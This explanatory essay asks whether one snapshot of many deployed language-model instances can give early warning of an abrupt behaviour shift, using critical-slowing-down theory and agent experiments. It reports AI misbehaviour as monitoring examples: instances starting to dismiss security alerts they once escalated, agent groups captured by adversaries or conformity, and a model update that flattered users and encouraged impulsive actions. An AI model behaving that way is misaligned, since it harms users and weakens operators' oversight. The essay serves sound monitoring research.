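# Can one snapshot of many deployed AI model instances warn of an abrupt change in their behaviour?

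## What a snapshot of many model instances could show

Early warning signals are statistics that change detectably before a system tips from one lasting state into another. Ecologists developed many of them for places such as lakes and drylands, where a slow change in conditions (more nutrients, less rain) can end in a sudden collapse. Most of these statistics need a long record of the same lake or field. For spatial early warning signals, a researcher instead measures many places once, at about the same time, and examines how the values vary across them. Network scientists have since extended this method to networks of all kinds, and a large deployment of AI models is, at least in theory, such a network.

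Suppose a company runs 300 copies of one language model to sort security alerts. Each running copy is an *instance*, which shares its weights with the others but has its own context, memory, tools and users. A *fleet* is all the instances that one operator runs and could measure together, and a *snapshot* is one measurement of every instance in the fleet at about the same time. The operator fears a *behaviour shift*, an abrupt and lasting change in how a large part of the fleet acts. For example, most instances might begin to dismiss alerts that they used to pass on to a human.

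Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, produced something of this sort in the laboratory. They had large populations of language-model agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see the running count of earlier recommendations, a runaway process produced extreme and unpredictable favourites, and the choices depended less and less on a song's own appeal. The populations generally herded far more than humans do, and their cascades were less self-correcting.

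A slowly changing condition, called the *driver*, usually pushes a system towards a shift of this kind. In a fleet, the driver could be the workload, the share of hostile inputs or how strongly instances influence each other. The *tipping point* is the driver value at which the system's current state stops being stable.

### Why the history may be missing

An operator with a year of measurements on every instance could watch each one individually. Often nobody has those measurements, partly because of contracts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. The older safety systems that work under this arrangement judge each interaction separately. The announcement also previews an extension of those systems that looks for patterns across related interactions,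 while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. A history can therefore exist without the model provider having access to it.

Zero retention is an exception, though, and it is getting harder to obtain for some of the strongest models. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Under its *Covered Models* policy, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption, and zero retention remains available for earlier models. Thirty days of logs may be enough if the driver changes within a week, but they would show very little of the lead-up to an abrupt change if the driver rises gradually over a year.

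Histories can also be missing for reasons other than contracts. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines does not have to send the developer any records. An instance that runs for an hour on one task never has a long history. An operator that has stored past conversations can still lack a history of the behaviour it wants to measure. If it decides in December to measure how readily instances dismiss a fixed set of alerts, it has no June results for comparison, because nobody showed the instances those alerts then.

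### Critical slowing down

The statistics rest on a simple property of many systems near a tipping point: they recover slowly. Take a single instance, and let z be the gap between some measured behaviour and its usual value. The standard equation for small fluctuations is

dz = −λz dt + σ dW

The first term pulls z back towards zero, and λ, the *recovery rate*, sets how fast. Without noise, a disturbance shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1/λ units of time. The second term adds random kicks of strength σ (dW is the increment of a Wiener process, which represents idealised noise). In a fleet, the kicks would come from odd requests, misleading documents, failed tool calls and randomness in the model's sampling.

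Pull and kicks settle into a balance. The pull lowers the average of z² at a rate of 2λ times its present value, and the kicks raise it by σ² per unit of time. The variance stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

Var(z) = σ² / (2λ)

If σ = 1, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the standard deviation from 0.71 to 2.24. The instance also takes ten times as long to recover from a disturbance, so the correlation between measurements one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. This fall of λ towards zero near a tipping point is called *critical slowing down*, and the higher variance and correlation are its two classic signs.

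How much warning the variance provides depends on how the recovery rate λ falls as the driver moves. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, describes the common case of a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. In its simplest form, dx/dt = u + x², the driver u rises towards a tipping point at zero and λ = 2√(−u), which falls from 1 at u = −0.25 to 0.1 at u = −0.0025. Starting from u = −0.25, the variance has grown by only 41% when the driver is halfway to the tipping point, and it reaches ten times its starting value when the driver has covered 99% of the distance.

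All of this assumes that σ, the size of the kicks, is fixed. If σ grows from 1 to 3.16 while λ stays at 1, the variance also rises tenfold, but no tipping point is near. Masuda notes that a plain noise process whose amplitude slowly grows can likewise produce a strong upward trend with no tipping point ahead. A fleet might show the same rise in variance when it takes on a new and more varied group of customers.

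### The same rise across many instances

An operator can look for the extra variance over time by measuring one instance repeatedly, but this takes many measurements. MacLaren, Aihara and Masuda (2025), in *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics*, suggest at least 50 samples for each level of the driver, and they point out that the driver may change during sampling.

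The alternative is to measure 300 instances once. If every instance fluctuates around the same usual value with the same λ and σ, and the kicks are independent across instances, the 300 values are draws from the distribution that one instance would trace out over a long period. Their variance then estimates σ²/(2λ) without a record of any instance over time.

No real fleet will meet these conditions exactly. Instances with different jobs have different usual values, which adds spread unrelated to recovery. Links between instances also matter, because they determine which combination of instances slows down. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (Masuda, 2026) shows that a disturbance that moves every instance by the same amount leaves the spread unchanged.

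Simulations nonetheless suggest that observing many units once can substitute for observing one unit over a long time. In *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026) simulated four kinds of system, including an epidemic and a community of species, on 40 networks. From each unit's value they subtracted its *baseline*, the unit's value when the system is safely far from the tipping point. The variance across units then outperformed the variance of a long record from one unit as a warning signal, and it kept most of its performance when the researchers left out up to 80% of the units. If a fleet of AI instances behaves like these simulated systems, an operator who could reach only a fifth of it might still learn something from a snapshot.

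### The statistics, with a fleet of six

Write xᵢ for the value measured on instance i, N for the number of instances and x̄ for their mean. The *cross-sectional variance*, which ecologists call spatial variance, is

V = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² / (N − 1)

The *cross-sectional skewness* measures how lopsided the same values are:

g₁ = μ₃ / μ₂^(3/2), with μₖ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)ᵏ / N

By convention, V has N − 1 in the denominator and the moments μₖ have N, and mixing the two up changes the result in a small fleet. Skewness is zero for a symmetric set of values and positive when the long tail lies above the mean. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, give two reasons why skewness may change before a shift. Units that move towards the alternative state take longer to return than units that move the other way, and some units may already be jumping to the alternative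 state and back.

The *coefficient of variation* expresses the spread relative to the mean, and has no value when the mean is zero:

CV = √V / |x̄|

*Moran's I* measures whether linked instances resemble each other:

I = (N / W) × Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if instances i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all Aᵢⱼ. Values near 1 mean linked instances are alike, values near 0 mean they are about as alike as unlinked ones, and negative values mean they tend to differ. This is the only one of the four statistics that requires a map of who influences whom.

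This example uses invented numbers for six instances, A to F. The operator takes one snapshot in a quiet month and another under heavy load. Each snapshot records every instance's average probability, in percentage points, of dismissing an alert from a fixed set.

| Snapshot | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | V | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
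| Heavy load | 7 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 0.88 |

In the quiet month the deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Their squares add up to 10, so V = 10/5 = 2. The cubes cancel, so the skewness is zero. Under heavy load the deviations are −5, −3, −1, 0, 1 and 8. Their squares add up to 100, so V = 20. The cubes add up to 360, so μ₃ = 60. With μ₂ = 16.7, the skewness is 60/68.0, or 0.88. The coefficient of variation rises from 0.14 to 0.37.

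The mean has barely moved and the variance has risen tenfold, which is what a fall in λ from 1 to 0.1 would produce. But instance F accounts for 64 of the 100 squared points. Without F, V drops to 5.8 and the skewness changes sign, to −0.40. In a fleet this small, one instance with a corrupted memory can produce the same pattern as an approaching tipping point.

### One snapshot, or several with nothing in between

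An operator without logs over time may have only a single snapshot, or may have a *snapshot series*, meaning several snapshots from different dates or levels of stress, with no record of what the instances did in between. The difference matters because the operator cannot work out a recovery rate from a single variance. A variance of 5 fits σ = 1 with λ = 0.1 and σ = 3.16 with λ = 1 equally well. In the invented fleet, a variance of 20 looks alarming only because the variance in the quiet month was 2.

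Published methods use a series of measurements. Kéfi and colleagues compute the statistic for each snapshot, then examine its trend along a gradient of worsening conditions. They also offer ways to check whether one snapshot differs from a random pattern, but they say that anticipating a transition requires the trend as well. MacLaren and colleagues simulated their networks at 100 values of the driver, restarting the system each time and taking one value per unit. Bandara and colleagues got their baselines by averaging over the first five driver values, which were far from the tipping point, so their method needs some history but not a continuous log. The method in Masuda's paper on sample variance needs eight variances before it can make its first fit.

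This requirement is modest for a fleet, because the operator has to keep only one number per instance per snapshot, and no conversations. The plain variance can be computed from different instances each time, provided that the new ones do the same kind of work as the old, so the instances can be short-lived. To subtract a baseline, however, the operator must measure the same instance twice or find a substitute. A series need not take months either. Kéfi and colleagues allow for snapshots from different places along a gradient, so an operator whose instances work under light, medium and heavy load could compare the groups in a single afternoon. This is an inference from ecology, and it depends on the groups being otherwise alike.

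### Whether anyone has tried it

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested these statistics on deployed model instances. The closest work uses simulated groups of language-model agents, and most of it follows them over time.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, came closest to testing for a warning. They ran populations of agents that sorted security alerts, and replaced some of the agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss. They then looked back over 84 runs, 18 of which ended with the honest agents captured, meaning that at least three quarters of them chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. The variance of the group's choices over a rolling six-round window distinguished windows before a capture from control windows with an AUC of 0.582, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When false alarms were limited to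 at most a tenth of the control windows, the variance alarm came before one of the 18 captures.

That is a poor result, but it counts for less against the method than it seems to. In the model that Magistrali and Shani fitted to their agents there is only one stable state, and the adversaries move it without ever destabilising it. A disturbance shrinks to 47% of its size at each step with no adversaries, and to 31% with six. Recovery gets faster under attack, so a statistic built on slowing down had nothing to pick up. (Their uncertainty range leaves a little room for a second stable state.)

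Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, found signs of slowing down in a simulated community of agents that gather, trade and fight over resources. When prompts told about half of the agents to reject benevolence, the correlation between the community's population on successive days rose from 0.985 to 0.993. By the one-unit equation, this means the recovery rate fell by about half. Across four conditions, the correlation was higher wherever a separate estimate put the community nearer to collapse. However, both estimates came from the same runs, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The researchers also measured only one number for the whole community over time, and did not measure the spread across agents.

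Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, measured the variance of agents' positions, but not as a warning. Twenty instances of Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, with payouts for certain positions and a bonus for sitting with neighbours. The variance would have been 21.25 if the agents had been spread evenly. Over 72 runs, the median variance was 0.00 and the highest was 4.85. When the two main payouts were nearly balanced, the random seed determined which one the whole group ended up at.

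This result poses a difficulty for the noise-driven picture. If σ is close to zero, σ²/(2λ) stays close to zero until λ has almost vanished, so a fleet could be very close to a shift with hardly any spread to measure. Part of the collapse may come from the measurement, since a choice among 16 positions doesn't register fluctuations too small to change an agent's choice. A finer measure, such as the probability an agent assigns to each position, might have shown some variation.

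## Deciding whether the feared shift is of a kind that gives warning

Slowing down can show up in a snapshot only if small disturbances keep arriving, and Qian's agents had almost none. The fleet also needs a state that persists from one moment to the next, and a driver that moves slowly compared with the fleet's own recovery. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, writes this setting as a pair of equations with weak random noise added:

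dx/dt = f(x, y) and dy/dt = r g(x, y)

Here x is the fast-changing state (the instances' behaviour), y is the driver, and r is a small number that makes the driver change slowly. An operator can check whether a fleet meets these conditions before collecting any data.

### A state that persists

If an instance starts every request with an empty context, keeps no memory and runs on frozen weights, a misleading document can spoil one answer but has no effect on the next request. In general, if a fraction a of a disturbance remains one request later, and each request adds a fresh disturbance of variance σ², the variance settles at σ²/(1 − a²). When a is near 1, this is close to σ²/(2λ), where λ is the recovery rate per request. For the stateless instance, a is always zero and the variance is always σ². It has no recovery rate that could fall, so an abrupt change in its behaviour must come from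 its inputs or settings.

Most agents carry some state from one turn to the next. In Claude Code, the model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can use it on later turns. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described a bug that deleted this reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive.

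Instances that keep no memory of their own can also share a state. In an invented example, the instances that serve one customer start afresh on every alert but read a common file of known false alarms, which any of them can add to. A wrong entry leads to wrong dismissals, and some of those lead to further wrong entries, so the state reinforces itself, which a mere store of facts does not do. If each wrong entry produces b new ones per day and reviewers remove a fraction c of them per day, an excess of wrong entries shrinks at the rate λ = c − b. When reviewers get busier, c falls, and λ falls with it.

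### A slow driver and small disturbances

V reflects the current λ only after disturbances have built up to their new balance. Masuda assumes that the system settles at each driver value before anyone records it. Settling takes longer and longer near a tipping point, so every real driver eventually moves too fast for this assumption to hold. According to Kuehn, the slow-driver approximation fails within a distance r^(2/3) of a saddle-node, up to a constant factor, where r is the driver's speed relative to the fleet's recovery. If the driver moves a thousand times more slowly than the fleet recovers, that distance is about 0.01 in the simple equation dx/dt = u + x². λ falls from 1 at u = −0.25 to 0.2 at that distance, so the variance can grow fivefold before the formula becomes unreliable.

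A driver that changes quickly can also cause a shift by itself. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a bifurcation, by noise and by the driver's rate of change. A fast enough change can carry a system away from its stable state even though a stable state exists at every driver value along the way. A fleet might cope with traffic that doubles over a month but fail when it doubles in ten minutes, and snapshots taken during the slow increase would give no warning of that failure.

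For a warning to appear, disturbances have to be small, because large ones knock the system out of its state early. They also have to push the system in a direction from which it recovers slowly. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes a population model with juveniles, adults and predators. Variance rose before the collapse only when noise hit the juveniles alone, and then only in the number of juveniles. The same noise applied to all three groups produced no signal.

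### What each kind of tipping point does to the variance

ε is the distance between the driver and the tipping point. Masuda derives the growth rates below, which apply to the part of V that comes from slowing down. They hold only if noise reaches the slowest-recovering combination of instances and that combination doesn't move every instance equally.

**Saddle-node.** In dx/dt = u + x², ε is −u and λ is 2√ε, as before, so V grows as ε^(−1/2). V doubles when the driver's remaining distance, ε, falls to a quarter of its value. After the jump, moving the driver slightly back does not restore the old state, because the new state is also stable.

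At a **transcritical** bifurcation, two states meet and exchange stability. In the example of the shared file of false alarms, λ = c − b is the distance to the tipping point, so λ falls in proportion to ε. If disturbances stay the same size, V grows in proportion to ε^(−1). It has grown tenfold by the time the driver has covered 90% of the distance, compared with 3.2-fold at a saddle-node.

Kuehn counts this bifurcation as an abrupt transition, while Boettiger and colleagues count it as a gradual one. The difference comes from the direction in which the system can move away from its old state. In the standard equation, dx/dt = yx − x², once the driver y has passed the tipping point, a disturbance below zero grows without limit, whereas one above zero settles at a new state nearby. A count of wrong entries can't go below zero, so in the example the errors would grow gradually.

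A **pitchfork** bifurcation occurs when a system has two equivalent alternatives, such as two equally good conventions for labelling alerts. The equation is dx/dt = yx − x³ or dx/dt = yx + x³. The fleet drifts gradually towards one alternative if the sign is minus (the supercritical form), but jumps if it is plus (the subcritical form). Before the tipping point, λ = ε in both forms, so V grows as ε^(−1) in both, and an operator cannot tell from this growth whether the coming change is mild or drastic.

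In a **Hopf** bifurcation, a steady state gives way to oscillations. For example, some instances might sort alerts while others review their decisions. When the sorters dismiss too many alerts, the reviewers push back and the sorters over-correct. A disturbance then dies away in shrinking swings. The rate at which they shrink falls in proportion to ε, and V grows as ε^(−1).

Masuda also proves that the slow pattern at a Hopf bifurcation is never uniform across the network, so it cannot cancel out of V. If all the instances moved together, a single number would describe them, and a single number governed by an equation of this type cannot oscillate. In the gradual form of the bifurcation, which is usually called supercritical but which Boettiger and colleagues call subcritical, the oscillations grow from nothing. In the abrupt form, the system jumps straight to large oscillations.

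### Abrupt shifts without slowing down, and the reverse

Some systems collapse while λ is well above zero. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain, spread over six patches, in which a small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any species changes beforehand. In another model, a prey population that fluctuates chaotically collapses as predation increases, and its variance falls before the collapse. Mathematicians call these sudden losses of a chaotic state *crises*.

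Their example from dryland vegetation is closer to a fleet. Once rainfall passes a value called the Maxwell point, one patch tips and then tips its neighbours. That value can be far from the one at which a patch would collapse by itself, so the other patches show no slowing down. A fleet could fail this way if one customer's instances changed and others copied them. A snapshot taken during the spread would contain a clear group of outliers, but the shift would already have begun.

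A large chance disturbance can also knock a system out of a state that is far from its stability limit, and V need not change beforehand. Boettiger and colleagues cite an analysis by Ditlevsen and Johnsen of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last glacial period. Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no slowing down in ice cores before the changes and attributed them to random fluctuations in the climate, although a later analysis reached a different conclusion.

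V can even fall as an abrupt shift becomes more likely. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) considers a state whose basin (the range of values from which the system returns) shrinks and steepens as the driver changes. The steeper sides make the system recover faster from disturbances, so variance and autocorrelation fall even though the smaller basin is easier to leave. An operator who watched only for rises would mistake this for an improvement. Magistrali and Shani's agents also recovered faster under attack, though for a different reason.

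A system that slows down without nearing a tipping point can produce a false alarm. In a grazing model that Boettiger and colleagues describe, the prey population declines smoothly as predation increases. The recovery rate falls and then rises, so the variance rises to a peak and then falls. Someone who measures the variance while it is rising cannot tell that no threshold lies ahead.

A fleet of stateless instances can produce a similar curve with no recovery rate involved. If gradual changes in the alerts raise the chance of dismissal from 10% to 90%, the variance of the yes-or-no decisions rises from 0.09 to 0.25 and then returns to 0.09.

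### Whether first-order transitions give warning

Physicists call a transition *first-order* when the system's state jumps, as when water boils, and *second-order* when the state changes continuously. The feared behaviour shift is a jump, so it matters whether first-order transitions give any warning.

Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that abrupt shifts give no advance warning, at least in systems that amplify whichever options are already most probable. Their model is a probability distribution over 50 options. Each step raises every probability to a power α, rescales the results to add up to one, and mixes in a small share β of an even distribution. This describes an AI model that repeatedly trains on its own output, and they argue that imitation between agents follows nearly the same rule. When α passes 1/(1 − β), an even spread over the options collapses onto a single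 option. They state that variance and autocorrelation remain finite up to this threshold and so provide no warning.

Their own stability proof suggests the opposite. Near the even spread, each step multiplies a small disturbance by a = (1 − β)α. This factor reaches 1 at the threshold, so the recovery rate falls to zero there. The update rule contains no noise, so it has no variance to measure. If each step also added a disturbance of variance σ², the variance would be σ²/(1 − a²), which is 1.3σ² with α at half its threshold value, 5.3σ² at 90% and 50σ² at 99%. The variance is finite everywhere below the threshold but rises steeply as α approaches it.

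A narrower version of the claim still holds. In experiments with a small neural network, Truong and Truong found that the even and collapsed states could both persist between 97% and 100% of the threshold, so a large disturbance could trigger the collapse before the threshold is reached. But at 97%, the variance in this calculation is already 17σ².

Hagstrom and Levin (2021), in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*, explain where the disagreement comes from. Picture a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Equilibrium physics places a first-order transition at the driver value where the valleys are equally deep. Nothing special happens there to the shape of the ball's own valley, so recovery doesn't slow down. But a system can stay in the shallower valley for a very long time, as diamond does even though graphite is the more stable form of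 carbon. If the driver keeps moving, that valley flattens and disappears. Physicists call this stability limit the *spinodal*. It is a saddle-node, and λ falls to zero as the system approaches it. (Hagstrom and Levin give a recovery time that grows as 1/ε, but the saddle-node equation gives 1/√ε.)

How much warning there is then depends on how early the system jumps. Kramers' formula, a standard result for escape from a valley, gives an estimate. For dx/dt = u + x² with noise of strength σ, the average wait before a jump is roughly

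T = (2π/λ) exp(λ³ / (3σ²))

Suppose λ starts at 1. With σ = 0.1, the wait for a jump is about 800 time units once λ has fallen to 0.5. If the driver changes over many thousands of units, the system will probably jump near λ = 0.5, when V has only doubled. With σ = 0.01, the wait is still about 1,800 units at λ = 0.1, where V has grown tenfold. Weaker noise therefore lets λ fall further and V grow by a larger factor before the jump, but the fluctuations start out a tenth as big and are harder to measure.

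Kundu, Bar and colleagues observed such an approach in a laboratory (*Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition*, 2023). Vanadium sesquioxide switches abruptly between conducting and insulating, at about 153 kelvin on cooling and 162 on heating, and releases or absorbs a lot of heat as it does. The researchers held a sample at one temperature after another and recorded the small fluctuations in its resistance. The fluctuations became larger and slower around the switch.

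Kundu and colleagues attribute this to long-range forces caused by strain in the crystal. With only short-range forces, a small region can switch by itself and spread long before the whole sample reaches its limit. By analogy, instances that all respond to one fleet-wide quantity, such as a shared ranking, might get closer to the limit before switching than instances that copy a few neighbours. But a fleet-wide quantity also tends to move all the instances together, and V does not measure this shared movement.

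*Universal Early Warning Signals of Phase Transitions in Climate Systems* (2022) reports tests of neural networks trained on simulations of the Ising model, a grid of units that tend to align with their neighbours. Networks trained on first-order transitions performed about as well as those trained on second-order ones, both on new Ising data and on other models. A trained network can use patterns other than the variance, so this result is stronger evidence that some warning sign exists than that V is one.

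### Steps imposed from outside

Many abrupt changes in deployed models involve no tipping point. Someone installs a new version, edits a system prompt or reroutes traffic, and the old behaviour does not become less stable beforehand.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began returning to the previous version. The update's changes included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

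A snapshot on 23 April could not have warned of this from the instances running the old version, because nothing about them was becoming unstable. Only a small test before the launch had put the new version in front of users. If a share p of instances has moved by an amount Δ, and the rest are unchanged, the variance rises by

p(1 − p)Δ²

Suppose Δ is twice the usual standard deviation across instances. With 1% of instances on the new version, V rises by 4%, which is too little to notice. Halfway through the rollout, V has doubled. When the rollout is complete, V is back at its original value, even though every instance has changed. The mean would show the change plainly, and comparing the test group's mean with everyone else's could show it before the launch.

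OpenAI did compare the two groups, but on general measures such as ratings and usage, which favoured the new version. It had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, and no statistic could have made up for that. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

The faults described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* built up in stages in August and September 2025, so there was more for a snapshot to detect. On 5 August a routing error began to send about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Deployments on 25 and 26 August had introduced two more bugs, both in how models pick the next word.

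Suppose an operator had measured 300 instances, and the wrong server lowered an instance's score by three standard deviations. In mid-August, an average of two or three of the 300 would have been affected, with a 9% chance that none were. V would have risen by 7%, which is less than the sampling error for 300 values (about 8% if the scores follow a normal distribution). At the peak, V would have risen by 121%, but the warning would have been of little use by then because user complaints had already spiked on 29 August.

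A search for individual outliers might have found the fault up to three weeks earlier. The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so an affected instance could have stood out again on a second measurement. But the search would only have detected a fault already present in part of the traffic. Nobody could have forecast the rise from 0.8% to 16% from a snapshot, because an unrelated engineering change caused it.

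Even detection requires a measure that registers the fault. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the degradation that users reported, partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. In 2026, a bug deleted reasoning from idle sessions. A test that opened a fresh session for every measurement would have missed it, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm its cause.

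### Testing a copy of the fleet

Boettiger and colleagues hold that slowing down can be used as a warning only if there is evidence of a saddle-node bifurcation, and they note that experiments to establish one are impractical in most natural systems. Such experiments are easier for a fleet operator, because software can be copied. The operator could run a few dozen copied instances on artificial traffic, raise the driver in small steps, pausing after each, and then lower it again. If behaviour jumps on the way up and returns only at a much lower driver value, the copies have two stable states over the range in between.

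The operator could also give the copies a misleading document at several driver values and time their return to normal, which measures λ directly. If λ hardly falls before the jump, an alarm based on variance has little to detect. The test covers only the drivers the operator thinks to vary, and artificial users may not reproduce the feedback of real ones.

The table assumes disturbances of constant size and a slow pattern that differs across instances.

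| Kind of shift | Abrupt? | λ beforehand | V beforehand | Use of a snapshot series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node, including a slow approach to a spinodal | Yes | Falls as √ε | Grows as ε^(−1/2) | Can warn, mostly late |
| Transcritical | Depends on the system | Falls as ε | Grows as ε^(−1) | Can warn, but the change may be mild |
| Pitchfork | Only if subcritical | Falls as ε | Grows as ε^(−1) | Can warn, but the change may be mild |
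| Hopf | Only if subcritical | Damping falls as ε | Grows as ε^(−1) | Can warn of oscillations |
| Noise-driven jump well before the stability limit | Yes | Little change, or rises | Little change, or falls | Little or no warning |
| Driver that moves too fast | Yes | Need not fall | Need not rise | No reliable warning |
| Crisis | Yes | No approach to zero | Flat or falling in the known examples | No reliable warning |
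| Local shift that spreads | Yes | No approach to zero elsewhere | Rises once the spread begins | Detection only |
| Smooth crossover | No | Dips, then recovers | Rises, then falls | False alarm |
| Step imposed from outside | Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged until part of the fleet has switched | Detection only |

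## How groups of language-model agents have shifted in experiments

Researchers have come close to such a test with simulated groups of language-model agents, but nobody appears to have published one on a copied fleet. The researchers ran dozens or thousands of agents, changed one condition and watched how the group responded. Some groups jumped between two lasting states, some changed smoothly, and some had no settled state to begin with. A snapshot taken beforehand would have been useful in only a few of these cases.

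### Agents that follow the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in a group of 50 one of two opinions. At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. They tried 100 pairs of opinions on nine models, with topics ranging from gun control to cats versus dogs.

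Let m be the balance of opinion: 1 if every agent supports the first option, −1 if every agent supports the second, and 0 if they split evenly. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed the same curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. β is the strength of conformity, and an agent with β = 0 chooses at random. h is the agent's own bias, in the same units as m, so an agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when the balance of opinion is −0.2. Physicists use this equation for a simple magnet in which each atom is influenced by the average of all the others.

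In a large group, the balance stops changing when it reproduces itself:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

When the agents prefer the first option, h is positive. If β is above 1 and h is positive but small, the equation has three solutions. In one, most agents follow their bias. In another, m is negative, and the majority keeps agents on the side they would not have chosen alone. The third lies between these two and is unstable. As h grows, the negative solution and the unstable one move toward each other until they merge and disappear at a value h_c, in a saddle-node bifurcation.

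To find h_c, note that the two sides of the equation have equal slopes where the solutions merge. The left side has slope 1. The right side has slope β(1 − tanh²), and tanh equals m there, so β(1 − m²) = 1. The size of the balance at the merger is therefore

m_s = √(1 − 1/β)

Solving the original equation for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in m = −m_s gives the boundary:

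h_c = m_s − artanh(m_s)/β

For β = 1.5, m_s is 0.577 and artanh(m_s) is 0.658, so h_c = 0.577 − 0.658/1.5, or about 0.14. A group with this much conformity can stay on the side it disfavours only if its bias is weaker than 0.14. With β = 2, the limit rises to 0.27.

De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups at a balance of 0.9 against their own bias, with 20 random pairs per model and ten runs per pair. Groups below the boundary tended to stay where they were, and groups above it returned to the option they preferred. More than 60% of the pairs fell below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. Rewording the prompt changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

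They also raised and lowered the number of "stubborn" agents, which never change their opinion. For one pair, about gender, the group held its view until the stubborn agents reached a critical number, then switched abruptly. As the number was lowered, the group returned to its first view only at a very different number. In another run with the same pair, 35 stubborn agents joined the 50 ordinary ones and later left, and the group kept its new opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents could change the group's view only while they were present. For some pairs, stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the group were enough to tip it.

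The observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones on average, but the sweep may have been too quick for the groups to settle. The researchers allowed 50 steps after each change. If a step means one agent's answer, as it does elsewhere in the study, each agent answered only about once before the next change. Sweeping too quickly makes the two jumps look further apart than they are.

### Where the slowing down would appear

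De Marzo and colleagues did not look for warning signs, but their equation allows a calculation. Count time so that each agent answers once per unit on average. The balance then changes at the rate tanh[β(m + h)] − m, and a small disturbance shrinks at the rate

λ = 1 − β(1 − m²)

This reaches zero at m_s, as expected at a saddle-node. If there are z stubborn agents for every ordinary one, the second term becomes β(1 − m²)/(1 + z), because the stubborn agents dilute ordinary agents' influence on each other.

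The trouble is that every agent reads nearly the same list, so a disturbance pushes all of them the same way. Code the opinions as 1 and −1, and their variance across the group is 1 − m², apart from a small correction for group size. V then follows entirely from the mean and adds nothing to it. The slowing down appears in m itself. In a large group of N agents, m varies over time with variance

Var(m) = (1 − m²) / (Nλ)

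The table applies these formulas to an invented group with β = 2 and no bias, in which stubborn agents argue against the prevailing opinion. The tipping point is 18.9 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones.

| Stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones | Ordinary agents holding the original opinion | λ | V across ordinary agents | Variance of m, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.83 | 0.08 | 1 |
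| 10 | 95% | 0.64 | 0.20 | 3.1 times |
| 18 | 87% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 20 times |

V rises here only because the minority grows from 2% to 13%, which a simple count would also show. The extra information is in the variance of m, but a single group provides only one value of m per snapshot, so an operator with one fully connected group would need a history of snapshots.

A snapshot would be more useful to an operator with 100 separate groups, for example one per customer, because it would contain 100 values of m. If the groups were alike and faced the same pressure, the variance of m across them would grow twentyfold, as in the last column. The groups would also have to be large. With only 50 agents each, many would jump before reaching the last row, because the random swings in m would be about as wide as the remaining distance to the unstable state.

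Identical agents that read the same list have almost the same probability of choosing each option, so measuring each agent more finely would not make V useful here. V can provide a separate warning sign only if agents see different parts of the group or respond differently to what they see.

### A community that recovered more slowly

The agent community of Zhang and colleagues had a similar tipping point, but in population size rather than opinion. Each day, residents chose one of three factories to work in. A factory with few workers produced very little, and residents who could not cover their daily consumption dropped out, so a community that became too small kept shrinking.

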